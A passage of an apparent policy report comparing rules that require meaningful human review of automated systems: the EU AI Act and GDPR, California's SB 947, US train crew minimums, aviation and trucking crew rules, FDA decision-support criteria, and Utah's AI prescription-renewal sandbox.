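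Enforcement may also be difficult. National market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility for it, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to make it harder to tell who is in charge, which could delay intervention. They also doubt that governments will pay for the technical expertise that supervision needs.

### The delay to December 2027

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as the hiring agent, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Sources that give August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III are outdated.

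In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards showing providers how to comply and the national bodies supervising them were both late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable case for giving providers more time, since a company can't easily design to a standard that doesn't exist, but a weaker one for delaying the deployer's duties. An employer needs usable instructions from the provider, but it doesn't need a technical standard to appoint a trained recruiter with the power to reverse a rejection.

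The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement in a joint opinion in January 2026 and asked lawmakers to keep it short. Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package as a retreat on fundamental rights. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay gives providers sixteen more months to market systems that qualify for this exemption. Until the duties begin, employers that pay for real review have no assurance that their competitors will have to do the same.

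The regulation amending the EU AI Act weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025 the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union replaced this with a duty to take measures that support such knowledge, arguing that the stricter version burdened small companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right in saying that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. Article 26 still separately requires training for overseers of high-risk systems, but an invoice clerk who watches an agent outside that category now has a weaker claim to training.

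The amendments also narrowed the product route. An AI component no longer counts as a safety component if its only purpose is to make a product more efficient or convenient. The amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves most AI requirements to machinery law, so oversight of a factory robot will depend mainly on that law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to the risk of overlapping rules.

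### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, already applies to the hiring agent. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

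Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". It doesn't apply if a recruiter really makes the decision, but it probably does if the recruiter just clicks through the agent's rejections. The applicant can't tell from the rejection letter which happened. The EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole in 2023 when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that sells candidate rankings might be in the same position if employers simply follow them.

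Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under a new Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, people affected by a significant automated decision can demand information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by London's local-government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, stresses that human review must be more than token.

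This gives employers an incentive to put a person into the process to avoid the cost of handling appeals, and the cheapest such person is one who approves everything. The law removes this advantage only if someone checks whether the person's involvement was meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO found that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests that some companies remove the human decision without meaning to.

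Huq argues that an older duty fills part of the gap for public bodies. Under the *Tameside* judgment of 1976, an official must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq thinks an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should also ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. The courts would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. This test is lenient, and private employers have no equivalent duty.

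### What the UK Parliament's committee means by "meaningful"

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the result of a year-long inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that having a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on the disagreement.

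Applying the test rigorously takes a lot of time. A recruiter who sees the agent's ranking before opening an application may find it hard to judge the application independently. The recruiter could record a view before seeing the ranking, but at three minutes each, the 4,000 rejected applications would take 200 hours a month, which would cancel much of the saving from the agent. An employer could have only a sample reviewed this way, but most of the rejected applicants would then still have had no human decision. The committee's test describes a good review but doesn't specify how many cases need one.

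The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that AI developers can pass legal responsibility on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power to prevent harm. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the committee's 20 recommendations, which include prior approval of high-risk systems and duties of care along the whole supply chain. The recommendations are not currently binding. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

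### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947 covers fewer decisions in more detail. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition of such a system covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, so it would include an agent that flags slow warehouse workers for dismissal.

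If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision. The employee can also ask for a description of their data that the system used.

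The reviewer may consult personnel files, work samples or witnesses, but the law also accepts the data that produced the output. A manager could confirm that a worker scanned 60 parcels an hour, as the system recorded, without asking whether the scanner was broken. SB 947 doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular training, authority or independence, each of which the EU or the British committee would want in some form. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer has a reason to describe the system's score as one factor among several.

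The burden of proof limits that tactic. Once it is clear in a civil case that the employer used an automated system, the employer must show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the duties concern discipline and termination, so an employer's lawyer might argue that the burden doesn't shift in a dismissal case.

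The office of Sen. McNerney, the author of California's SB 947, presented the bill as a way to keep "robo bosses" from firing people without human involvement. Its duties don't cover hiring, pay or shifts. Successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" in much of the bill, dropped workers' right to sue on their own behalf, and removed "deactivation", which usually means that a platform closes a gig worker's account, from the main duties. The remaining references to deactivation seem to be left over from an earlier draft. The bill therefore probably excludes many people whose work is already closely managed by software. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 947 was itself a narrower version of a bill that the governor had vetoed, with labour unions as the sponsor and a business coalition led by the California Chamber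 of Commerce in opposition.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager who costs $60 an hour needs two hours to corroborate a dismissal, real review costs $120. The penalty alone would then deter an employer only if the state caught about one violation in four. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which may matter more to a large employer, but the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor would have to take up the case.

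### What an inspector could check

An inspector can easily confirm that an employer appointed an overseer or sent a notice, but needs different evidence to find out whether the overseer thought about a case.

| Rule | What the records can show | What would expose a hollow check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design documents, instructions, a working override and stop function | Ordinary overseers fail to notice errors in a trial |
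| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers' names, training and powers; six months of logs | Caseloads too large for anyone to read |
| GDPR, Article 22, and its UK successor | Who took the decision and how the company handled challenges | Reviewers who see only a score, or never depart from it |
| SB 947 | The notice to the employee, the reviewer's name, the supporting evidence | Corroboration that repeats the score or came after the dismissal |

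The ICO's *Human review* gives more practical guidance than any of these laws. In it, the ICO tells organisations to log each case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with reasons, and to give reviewers training, independence and a manageable caseload. Caseload is the easiest of these to verify, because an inspector can calculate the time spent per application from the logs without judging the applications themselves. For example, a recruiter who processes 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

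Override rates are harder to interpret. A recruiter who never disagrees with the agent may be inattentive, or the agent may be good. An inspector could tell the two apart by planting a few applications from strong candidates and making the agent reject them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* criticises both EU laws for neglecting the quality of oversight and calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. Planted cases would be one way to assess this, but neither the EU laws nor SB 947 expressly requires them.

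## Minimum crew rules on trains, aircraft and trucks

An inspector can check whether a train has two people on board by counting them, which is much easier than finding out whether a recruiter really considered a job application. Transport companies have also been replacing crew with machinery for decades, so regulators have had to decide how much proof to require before letting them remove another crew member. The main example is the US rule on train crews. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court's decision in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) covers the arguments for and against it.

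### Two people unless the railroad proves otherwise

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the default crew on US trains. One is the locomotive engineer, who drives, and the other is usually a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Both must travel with the train and be able to communicate directly with each other. Some tourist, passenger and remote-controlled trains are exempt.

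A smaller railroad can run a train with one person after notifying the agency, as long as the train doesn't carry certain hazardous materials. It can carry those materials too if it was already doing so with one person at least two years before the rule took effect in June 2024. The railroad must have operating rules for radio contact and for emergencies in which a second person would normally help. It must also fit the locomotive with an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer touches no controls for a set time (about two minutes at low speed).

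The largest railroads need the agency's approval first, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. The petition must cover 15 topics, including the route, the top speed, the engineer's hours and the weight of the train. It must also include a risk assessment. The railroad lists the hazards of removing the second person, estimates the risk from each, proposes countermeasures and then estimates the risks again. For example, a coupling might break two miles behind the locomotive, and the railroad might propose sending a repair crew by truck.

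The public then has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. It approves only if one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. A railroad that gets approval must send in safety data every year.

The burden of proof therefore lies with whoever wants to remove the human. If nobody knows whether one person is as safe as two, the train keeps two. Before 2024, a railroad could drop the conductor despite the same uncertainty, unless the agency found grounds for an emergency order, possibly after a serious accident.

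A railroad would struggle to meet this burden with accident statistics alone. In 2022, US trains had 1.34 accidents caused by human error per million train miles. If a railroad ran one-person crews for a million train miles and they were as safe as two-person crews, it would have a 61% chance of recording no more than one such accident. If one-person crews doubled the risk, the chance would still be 25%. A good trial result is therefore weak evidence that one-person crews are as safe, so the decision depends mostly on how the agency judges the risk assessment.

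The railroads that challenged the rule called the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". In *Report*, Luczak relays a similar view from the editor of the trade magazine *Railway Age*. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed the complaint as speculation, but the agency's lawyer had told the judges that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule. Only decisions on actual petitions can show whether the approval route works.

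### From Lac-Mégantic to the 2024 rule

US train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and no federal rule set a minimum. In July 2013 an engineer working alone left a crude-oil train parked on a slope for the night. It rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that having a one-person crew contributed to the accident.

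A second oil-train accident that year, at Casselton, North Dakota, is better evidence for larger crews. The oil train hit a derailed grain train, and crew members kept the fire from spreading further. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, partly because of these two accidents.

In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) withdrew the proposal because it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than two-person crews. It now attributed Lac-Mégantic to the engineer's failure to follow rules, and thought that one person with a good emergency plan could have managed the response at Casselton. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline states the opposite of the later ruling, reports that the agency's head also relied on a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The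 Association of American Railroads, the large railroads' trade body, had commissioned the study, which found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer.

The agency also tried to use the withdrawal to override state laws that required larger crews. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down the withdrawal. It reasoned that the agency had in effect authorised one-person train crews nationwide, and that a lack of data couldn't justify this either.

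The agency proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. The agency says the final rule also overrides state crew laws, so a state couldn't require a second crew member where the agency had accepted a one-person crew.

### The evidence for a second person

The agency admitted that it lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars. On 11 August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to accept four other grounds for the rule, which vary in strength.

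The agency first pointed out that some freight trains are now nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by 41% between 2013 and 2022. But both sides agreed that the largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people. Much of the increase must therefore have happened with a second person on board, so it is weak evidence of the danger of having only one. Judge Branch objected in dissent that the agency never linked these accidents to crew size, and that its evidence on train length came from a study of the years 2008 to 2017.

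The industry's preferred statistics have the same flaw. The Washington Examiner's *The Railway Safety Act would stand in the way of energy abundance* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the overall accident rate has fallen by 40% since 2005. Accidents from human error could have become more common even as the overall rate fell, and most trains had two-person crews during that period.

One part of the agency's argument doesn't depend on trends. An unattended train needs hand brakes set on its cars because air brakes can't be relied on to hold it. The agency says one person can't set and test the hand brakes without breaking its rules, so someone other than the engineer has to do this physical task, although that person might also do it badly.

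The agency's second ground was six research reports on the crew's mental workload, which describe how engineers and conductors share information and catch each other's mistakes. None of the reports measured whether one-person trains have more accidents. The agency had called the same reports insufficient in 2019, and it explained the change mainly by saying it had given their safety concerns too little weight at that time.

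Third, the agency cited uncertainty about positive train control, a system that brakes automatically to prevent collisions and speeding. The system sometimes fails, and the agency listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system doesn't perform. Branch replied that the source for this uncertainty was a report from 2009. The list is more convincing because it shows what a railroad would have to replace.

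The fourth ground was testimony from railway workers and others. A former engineer recalled that a young child on the track didn't move when he sounded the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away. Another witness described a second crew member helping to clear a crossing for an ambulance. Accident statistics leave out prevented accidents, so testimony is one of the few ways to learn about them. But it can't show how often a second person saves a life, and people are less likely to volunteer stories about a conductor who distracted the engineer.

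Opponents overstate their case as well. The American Energy Alliance (2026), a lobby group, told politicians that extensive data show no connection between crew size and accidents. One-person trains are uncommon in the US and run mostly on smaller railroads, which generally have simpler operations, so a raw comparison with the large railroads would reveal little. The agency's accident form also didn't record how many people were in the controlling cab, although federal accident investigators had asked the agency in 2016 to collect that information.

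A second person is probably useful in some rare emergencies, but nobody knows how many accidents the rule prevents. The court asked only whether the agency had considered the relevant issues and explained itself reasonably, so it didn't have to decide this. It quoted an earlier judgment that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". Branch thought an agency that reverses its view of largely the same evidence should explain itself better.

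### What the second person costs

The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, paperwork and risk assessments. It left out the wages of conductors whom railroads would otherwise have dropped, reasoning that a railroad can avoid this cost by getting approval. The court accepted this reasoning. Branch objected that a railroad must pay the second person while it waits for a decision, and indefinitely if approval is denied.

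Counting the missing wages could change whether the rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million, so a rule that costs $6.6 million is worthwhile if it prevents one death in twenty years. But if the rule keeps 1,000 conductors in work at $100,000 a year each, it costs $100 million a year and would have to prevent seven or eight deaths annually, or an equivalent amount of injury and damage. The figure of 1,000 is invented, as the agency published no estimate of its own.

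The rule probably adds little to the railroads' wage bills for now. The GW Regulatory Studies Center criticised an earlier version as pointless because two-person crews were already the norm. That is an advantage for a rule meant to prevent a race to the bottom, because a minimum costs least to introduce while every large competitor still meets it. The railroads' determined opposition suggests that at least some of them expected to run trains with fewer than two crew members.

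### Making the rule harder to repeal

A future administration could withdraw the rule, as the agency withdrew its proposal in 2019. The Association of American Railroads asked for the rule's repeal in 2025, according to *Labor Overview* (2025), a briefing written from the unions' side. The Trump administration still sent a lawyer to defend the rule in court that June, according to SMART-TD (2025), the main union of train crews. In *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act builds momentum*, the union argues that Congress should write the minimum crew size into law so that an agency can't reverse it.

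Congress has come close to passing a two-person crew mandate for trains. On 21 May 2026 a Republican-led House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which includes the mandate, to a large transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) links President Trump's support for the act to efforts to win union votes in the midterm elections. The committee then approved the whole $580 billion bill by 62 to 2, but Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) warns that the rail provision could reduce support for the bill on the House floor.

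A month later the bill had stalled, partly over highway funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026). In September Congress instead extended existing transport programmes to 11 December, and Kimble (2026) expected that the full bill would not pass before winter. The committee's chairman still wants to pass it before this Congress ends, according to the AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding*.

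The mandate would apply to the largest railroads, according to *Growing number of industries come out against the Railway Safety Act*, in which Americans for Tax Reform opposes it. Railroads say the bill would cost them billions, but that figure also includes new sensors and inspections. A law would make the crew minimum more permanent, but could also make it more rigid. If the law had no approval route like the one in the current rule, a railroad with good evidence for a one-person crew would have to persuade Congress to change it.

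### One pilot in the cockpit

Airlines need at least two pilots on large passenger jets. On long flights they carry one or two more, so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise, the usually quiet middle of a flight, while a second pilot sleeps. An airline could then operate some long flights with two pilots instead of three.

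The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of this idea in 2025. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that having one pilot at the controls was as safe as having two. The pilot on duty might fall ill or doze off, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A sleeping colleague could be woken, but people think slowly for some minutes after waking, and an emergency may need a decision within seconds. The controls would also be unattended whenever the pilot on duty went to the toilet.

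The study did not find that flying with one pilot in cruise would cause more crashes, but, as with trains, the lack of proof that it would be safe counted against removing a crew member. EASA's conclusion depends on current cockpit design, so manufacturers know what they would have to change, for example by building a system that detects an incapacitated pilot and flies the aircraft safely until the other pilot is ready to take over.

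Aviation's history suggests that a company can sometimes meet such a burden. Large jets used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and fuel. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that the new jets of the time could fly safely with only two pilots, and airlines gradually stopped employing flight engineers.

### A human in the driverless truck

Trucks compete with trains for freight, so a rule that binds every railroad can still leave all of them at a disadvantage. The railroads raised this with the Eleventh Circuit, citing a study's warning that automation could give trucking companies lower labour costs.

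California's legislature passed bills in 2023 (AB 316) and 2024 (AB 2286) that would have required a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's vehicle regulators already had the powers they needed. In April 2025 those regulators proposed to end their ban on testing heavy autonomous trucks on public roads. Under the proposal, manufacturers would test with a safety driver first and could later apply to test without one.

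The vetoed bills and the regulators' proposal both start by requiring a human on board, but they set different conditions for lifting that requirement. AB 316 tied any change to an official report on safety and jobs, due in 2029 or later, followed by a review in the legislature, so a company with excellent safety data in 2026 would have had to wait. The regulators' proposal is closer to the train rule, because a company could move to the next stage by producing evidence.

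A safety operator also has less to do than a conductor, who has separate work throughout the trip. The operator mostly watches the vehicle drive itself and has to take over on the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

Private pressure can put a person back where the law doesn't require one. The trucking company Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025. Within weeks it moved an observer into the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

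### What carries over to software agents

Crew rules are easy to enforce because inspectors can see when a crew member is missing, and a railroad can't move its tracks abroad to avoid the rules. In the earlier game between two invoice firms, a fine of about 4.5 would be enough to deter violations if an inspector caught nine in ten violators, while deterring hollow reviews would take a fine of 200.

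Counting people doesn't work as well for software. A company can run one agent that pays 10,000 invoices or split the work among 50 agents, so a rule of one person per agent could require one person or 50 for the same work. A limit on each reviewer's caseload is closer to a minimum crew, but it can't ensure that the reviewer pays attention. The alerter has the same limitation, because it detects whether an engineer is responding but not whether the engineer is watching the signals. A similar device for invoice review wouldn't detect a clerk who approves every invoice without reading it.

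The conductor's job suggests a partial remedy, giving the person a separate task that leaves evidence. For instance, before the first payment to a supplier's new bank account, a rule could require a clerk to phone the supplier on a number already on file and write down who confirmed the change. The clerk might still do this carelessly, but an inspector could phone a few suppliers to check, and even a careless call would stop some frauds.

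Reversing the burden of proof should work better for agents than for trains, because a firm can test an agent much faster. An invoice firm could plant 1,000 fake invoices among work a clerk reviews and another 1,000 among work only software checks. If the clerk missed 10% and the software 15%, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. A railroad might need years of one-person operation to learn as much. The invoice test would still cover only the kinds of fraud someone had thought to plant, so it would be weaker evidence about rare disasters.

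Whether software passes an "as safe or safer" test depends on which human reviewers it is compared with. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the company's human testers did, so it would easily have passed against them, but it might not have passed against well-rested reviewers handling ten cases an hour. The train rule largely avoids this problem because other federal rules cover the qualifications of engineers and conductors. A rule for agents would have to define the human review that the software must match, including the reviewer's training and caseload.

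Approvals for agents would also go out of date faster. A locomotive stays much the same for years, but a company might replace its agent's model before a 120-day review ended. Under the train rule, a new owner can't assume that a railroad's permission for one-person crews still applies. A rule for agents would need a similar provision for new models and tools, requiring a quick repeat of the original test before the agent could keep working without human approval.

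## Clinician review of medical AI

Like the railway agency, regulators of medical software can either require a person or accept proof that the work is safe without one. Under US federal law, software that advises a clinician can be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but software that acts alone generally can't. Utah is trying something closer to the approval route for one-person trains. Doctors there check every decision of an AI system that renews prescriptions, and will check fewer as evidence of its safety builds up.

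### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
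2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat someone.

A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug to a doctor, and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion, can meet all four criteria. It fails the last two if it sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy. Software that reads X-rays fails the first, even if a radiologist carefully checks its results.

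Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but its maker usually needs the FDA's authorisation first. LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It gives staff at an ordinary clinic a recommendation on whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the image. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't. Federal law therefore already allows autonomous medical software if its maker produces evidence of this kind.

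### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software did not meet it if the software gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it supported an urgent decision. The FDA reasoned that automation bias is more likely when clinicians see a single answer or have little time.

Under the January 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The risk of automation bias is therefore no longer enough to subject a single recommendation to device regulation. Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth criterion, because a clinician who has to act within minutes may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

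The change has a sensible rationale, because showing a doctor two worse drugs when the guidelines support only one doesn't make the doctor think harder. But a single recommendation is the easiest kind to approve without reading it, and the AI's maker will usually be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

An older weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns what a clinician can review and what the maker intends, so a company doesn't have to show that clinicians review anything. Suppose two companies sell the same prescribing software. One lets it act alone and has to seek authorisation, perhaps after a trial with hundreds of patients. The other adds a page of reasons and an approval button for a doctor, and needs no authorisation. If doctors press the button after five seconds, patients get much the same service from both, but only the first company had to prove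 that its software works.

A company can therefore save the cost of a trial by keeping a nominal reviewer, much as an employer can avoid appeals under European data protection law by adding a person to an automated decision. Malpractice liability offers some protection, since a doctor who can be sued has a reason to read what they approve. The protection is weaker if doctors rarely hear about the harm their approvals caused.

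### How Utah's trial works

Doctronic, a health technology company, is trialling an AI system in Utah that renews patients' prescriptions without an appointment. Because the system deals with patients, it doesn't fit the exemption for software that advises professionals. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own laws, so the trial could end if the FDA decided to intervene after all.

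The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", creates a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a government suspends some rules for a named firm. Utah agreed not to treat the renewals as unlicensed medical practice, and not to discipline a clinician who lends their name to a renewal as its prescriber but never deals with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a professional who hasn't looked at it.

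A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks this against a national database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. About 190 drugs are permitted, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

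The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts describe these phases in ways the signed agreement does not support. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, applies advance review to the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The company's list has at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 advance reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will sample only 10% of cases in phase two.

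Dinsmore also reports that patients pay $4 for a renewal. If we assume a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, full review costs $7.50 per renewal, nearly twice the fee. Reviewing one case in ten costs 75 cents per renewal. At anything close to these figures, the service makes money only once doctors stop checking most cases, and a rival that had to keep full review couldn't match the fee.

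### What the first results can show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

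The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare, although the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic has a clear interest in reaching the later phases. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the doctor could both approve the drug, and the case would count as agreement. The 91% agreement rate therefore measures how often the system and a doctor reach the same conclusion from the same information, without testing whether that information is correct or complete.

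A second figure, 97%, is the share of all recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. It looks better than it should because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system by asking for more information. This procedure could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A second opinion on the renewals that the first doctor approved might have turned up objections too.

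The sample is also small. If it covered all 250 patients of phase one, with one request each, the system would have recommended 180 renewals and doctors would have agreed with about 164. Allowing for chance, the true rate of agreement could then be anywhere from roughly 87% to 95%. With about 190 drugs on the list, each would average little more than one patient, and doctors might never see the system handle some of them.

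Rare harm is even harder to rule out. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring, but the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 80 after 250 patients without any, or one in 400 after 1,250. In phase one, doctors also stop some bad renewals before they reach patients, which partly explains the absence of harm. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it plans to measure in later phases.

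### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although it was due to receive performance results under it. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works. Patients who keep getting refills without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

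State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They added that the board had only an advisory role, and invited it to review the data and future proposals. Their reply is persuasive about phase one, but they said less about the board's main concern, which applies mostly to the later phases, when patients will receive drugs without a doctor's prior approval.

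The state gave a fuller answer on 6 May, in a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded that the prescription database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or latest diagnosis. It also conceded that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the trial covers.

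The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude many of them. The office also argued that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without checking recent tests, and a pharmacist in Utah can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

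This comparison may be fair to Doctronic, but it only requires software to match perfunctory human review. A better comparison is with the care the patient would otherwise have had. A patient with no doctor might otherwise get no medicine, while for a patient with a good doctor, a cheap automatic renewal could replace a conversation that would have uncovered a problem.

The memorandum also shows that the vetting before launch missed problems with the drug list. The office wrote that the list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, it proposed requiring current laboratory values for three drugs that prevent blood clots and a blood test for a diuretic. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Consulting the boards earlier might have caught these problems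 before the first patient used the system.

The dispute has since eased. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that members discussed forming a working group with the AI office that month, though one complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to. Fierce Healthcare reports that the board and the office have now set up a joint group.

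### Deciding when doctors can stop checking

Utah's three phases are a practical way to shift the burden of proof for software to the company. Full review at the start protects the first patients and produces a comparison between the system and a doctor. The cost of review then falls as the evidence grows, which gives the company a reason to produce evidence that it would not have if every case had to be reviewed permanently. But the method depends on what the company must show before each step, and the Doctronic agreement is vague about this. It lists measures such as the rate of agreement with doctors but sets no pass mark for any of them. In its letter to the board, the state promised only that the system would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two.

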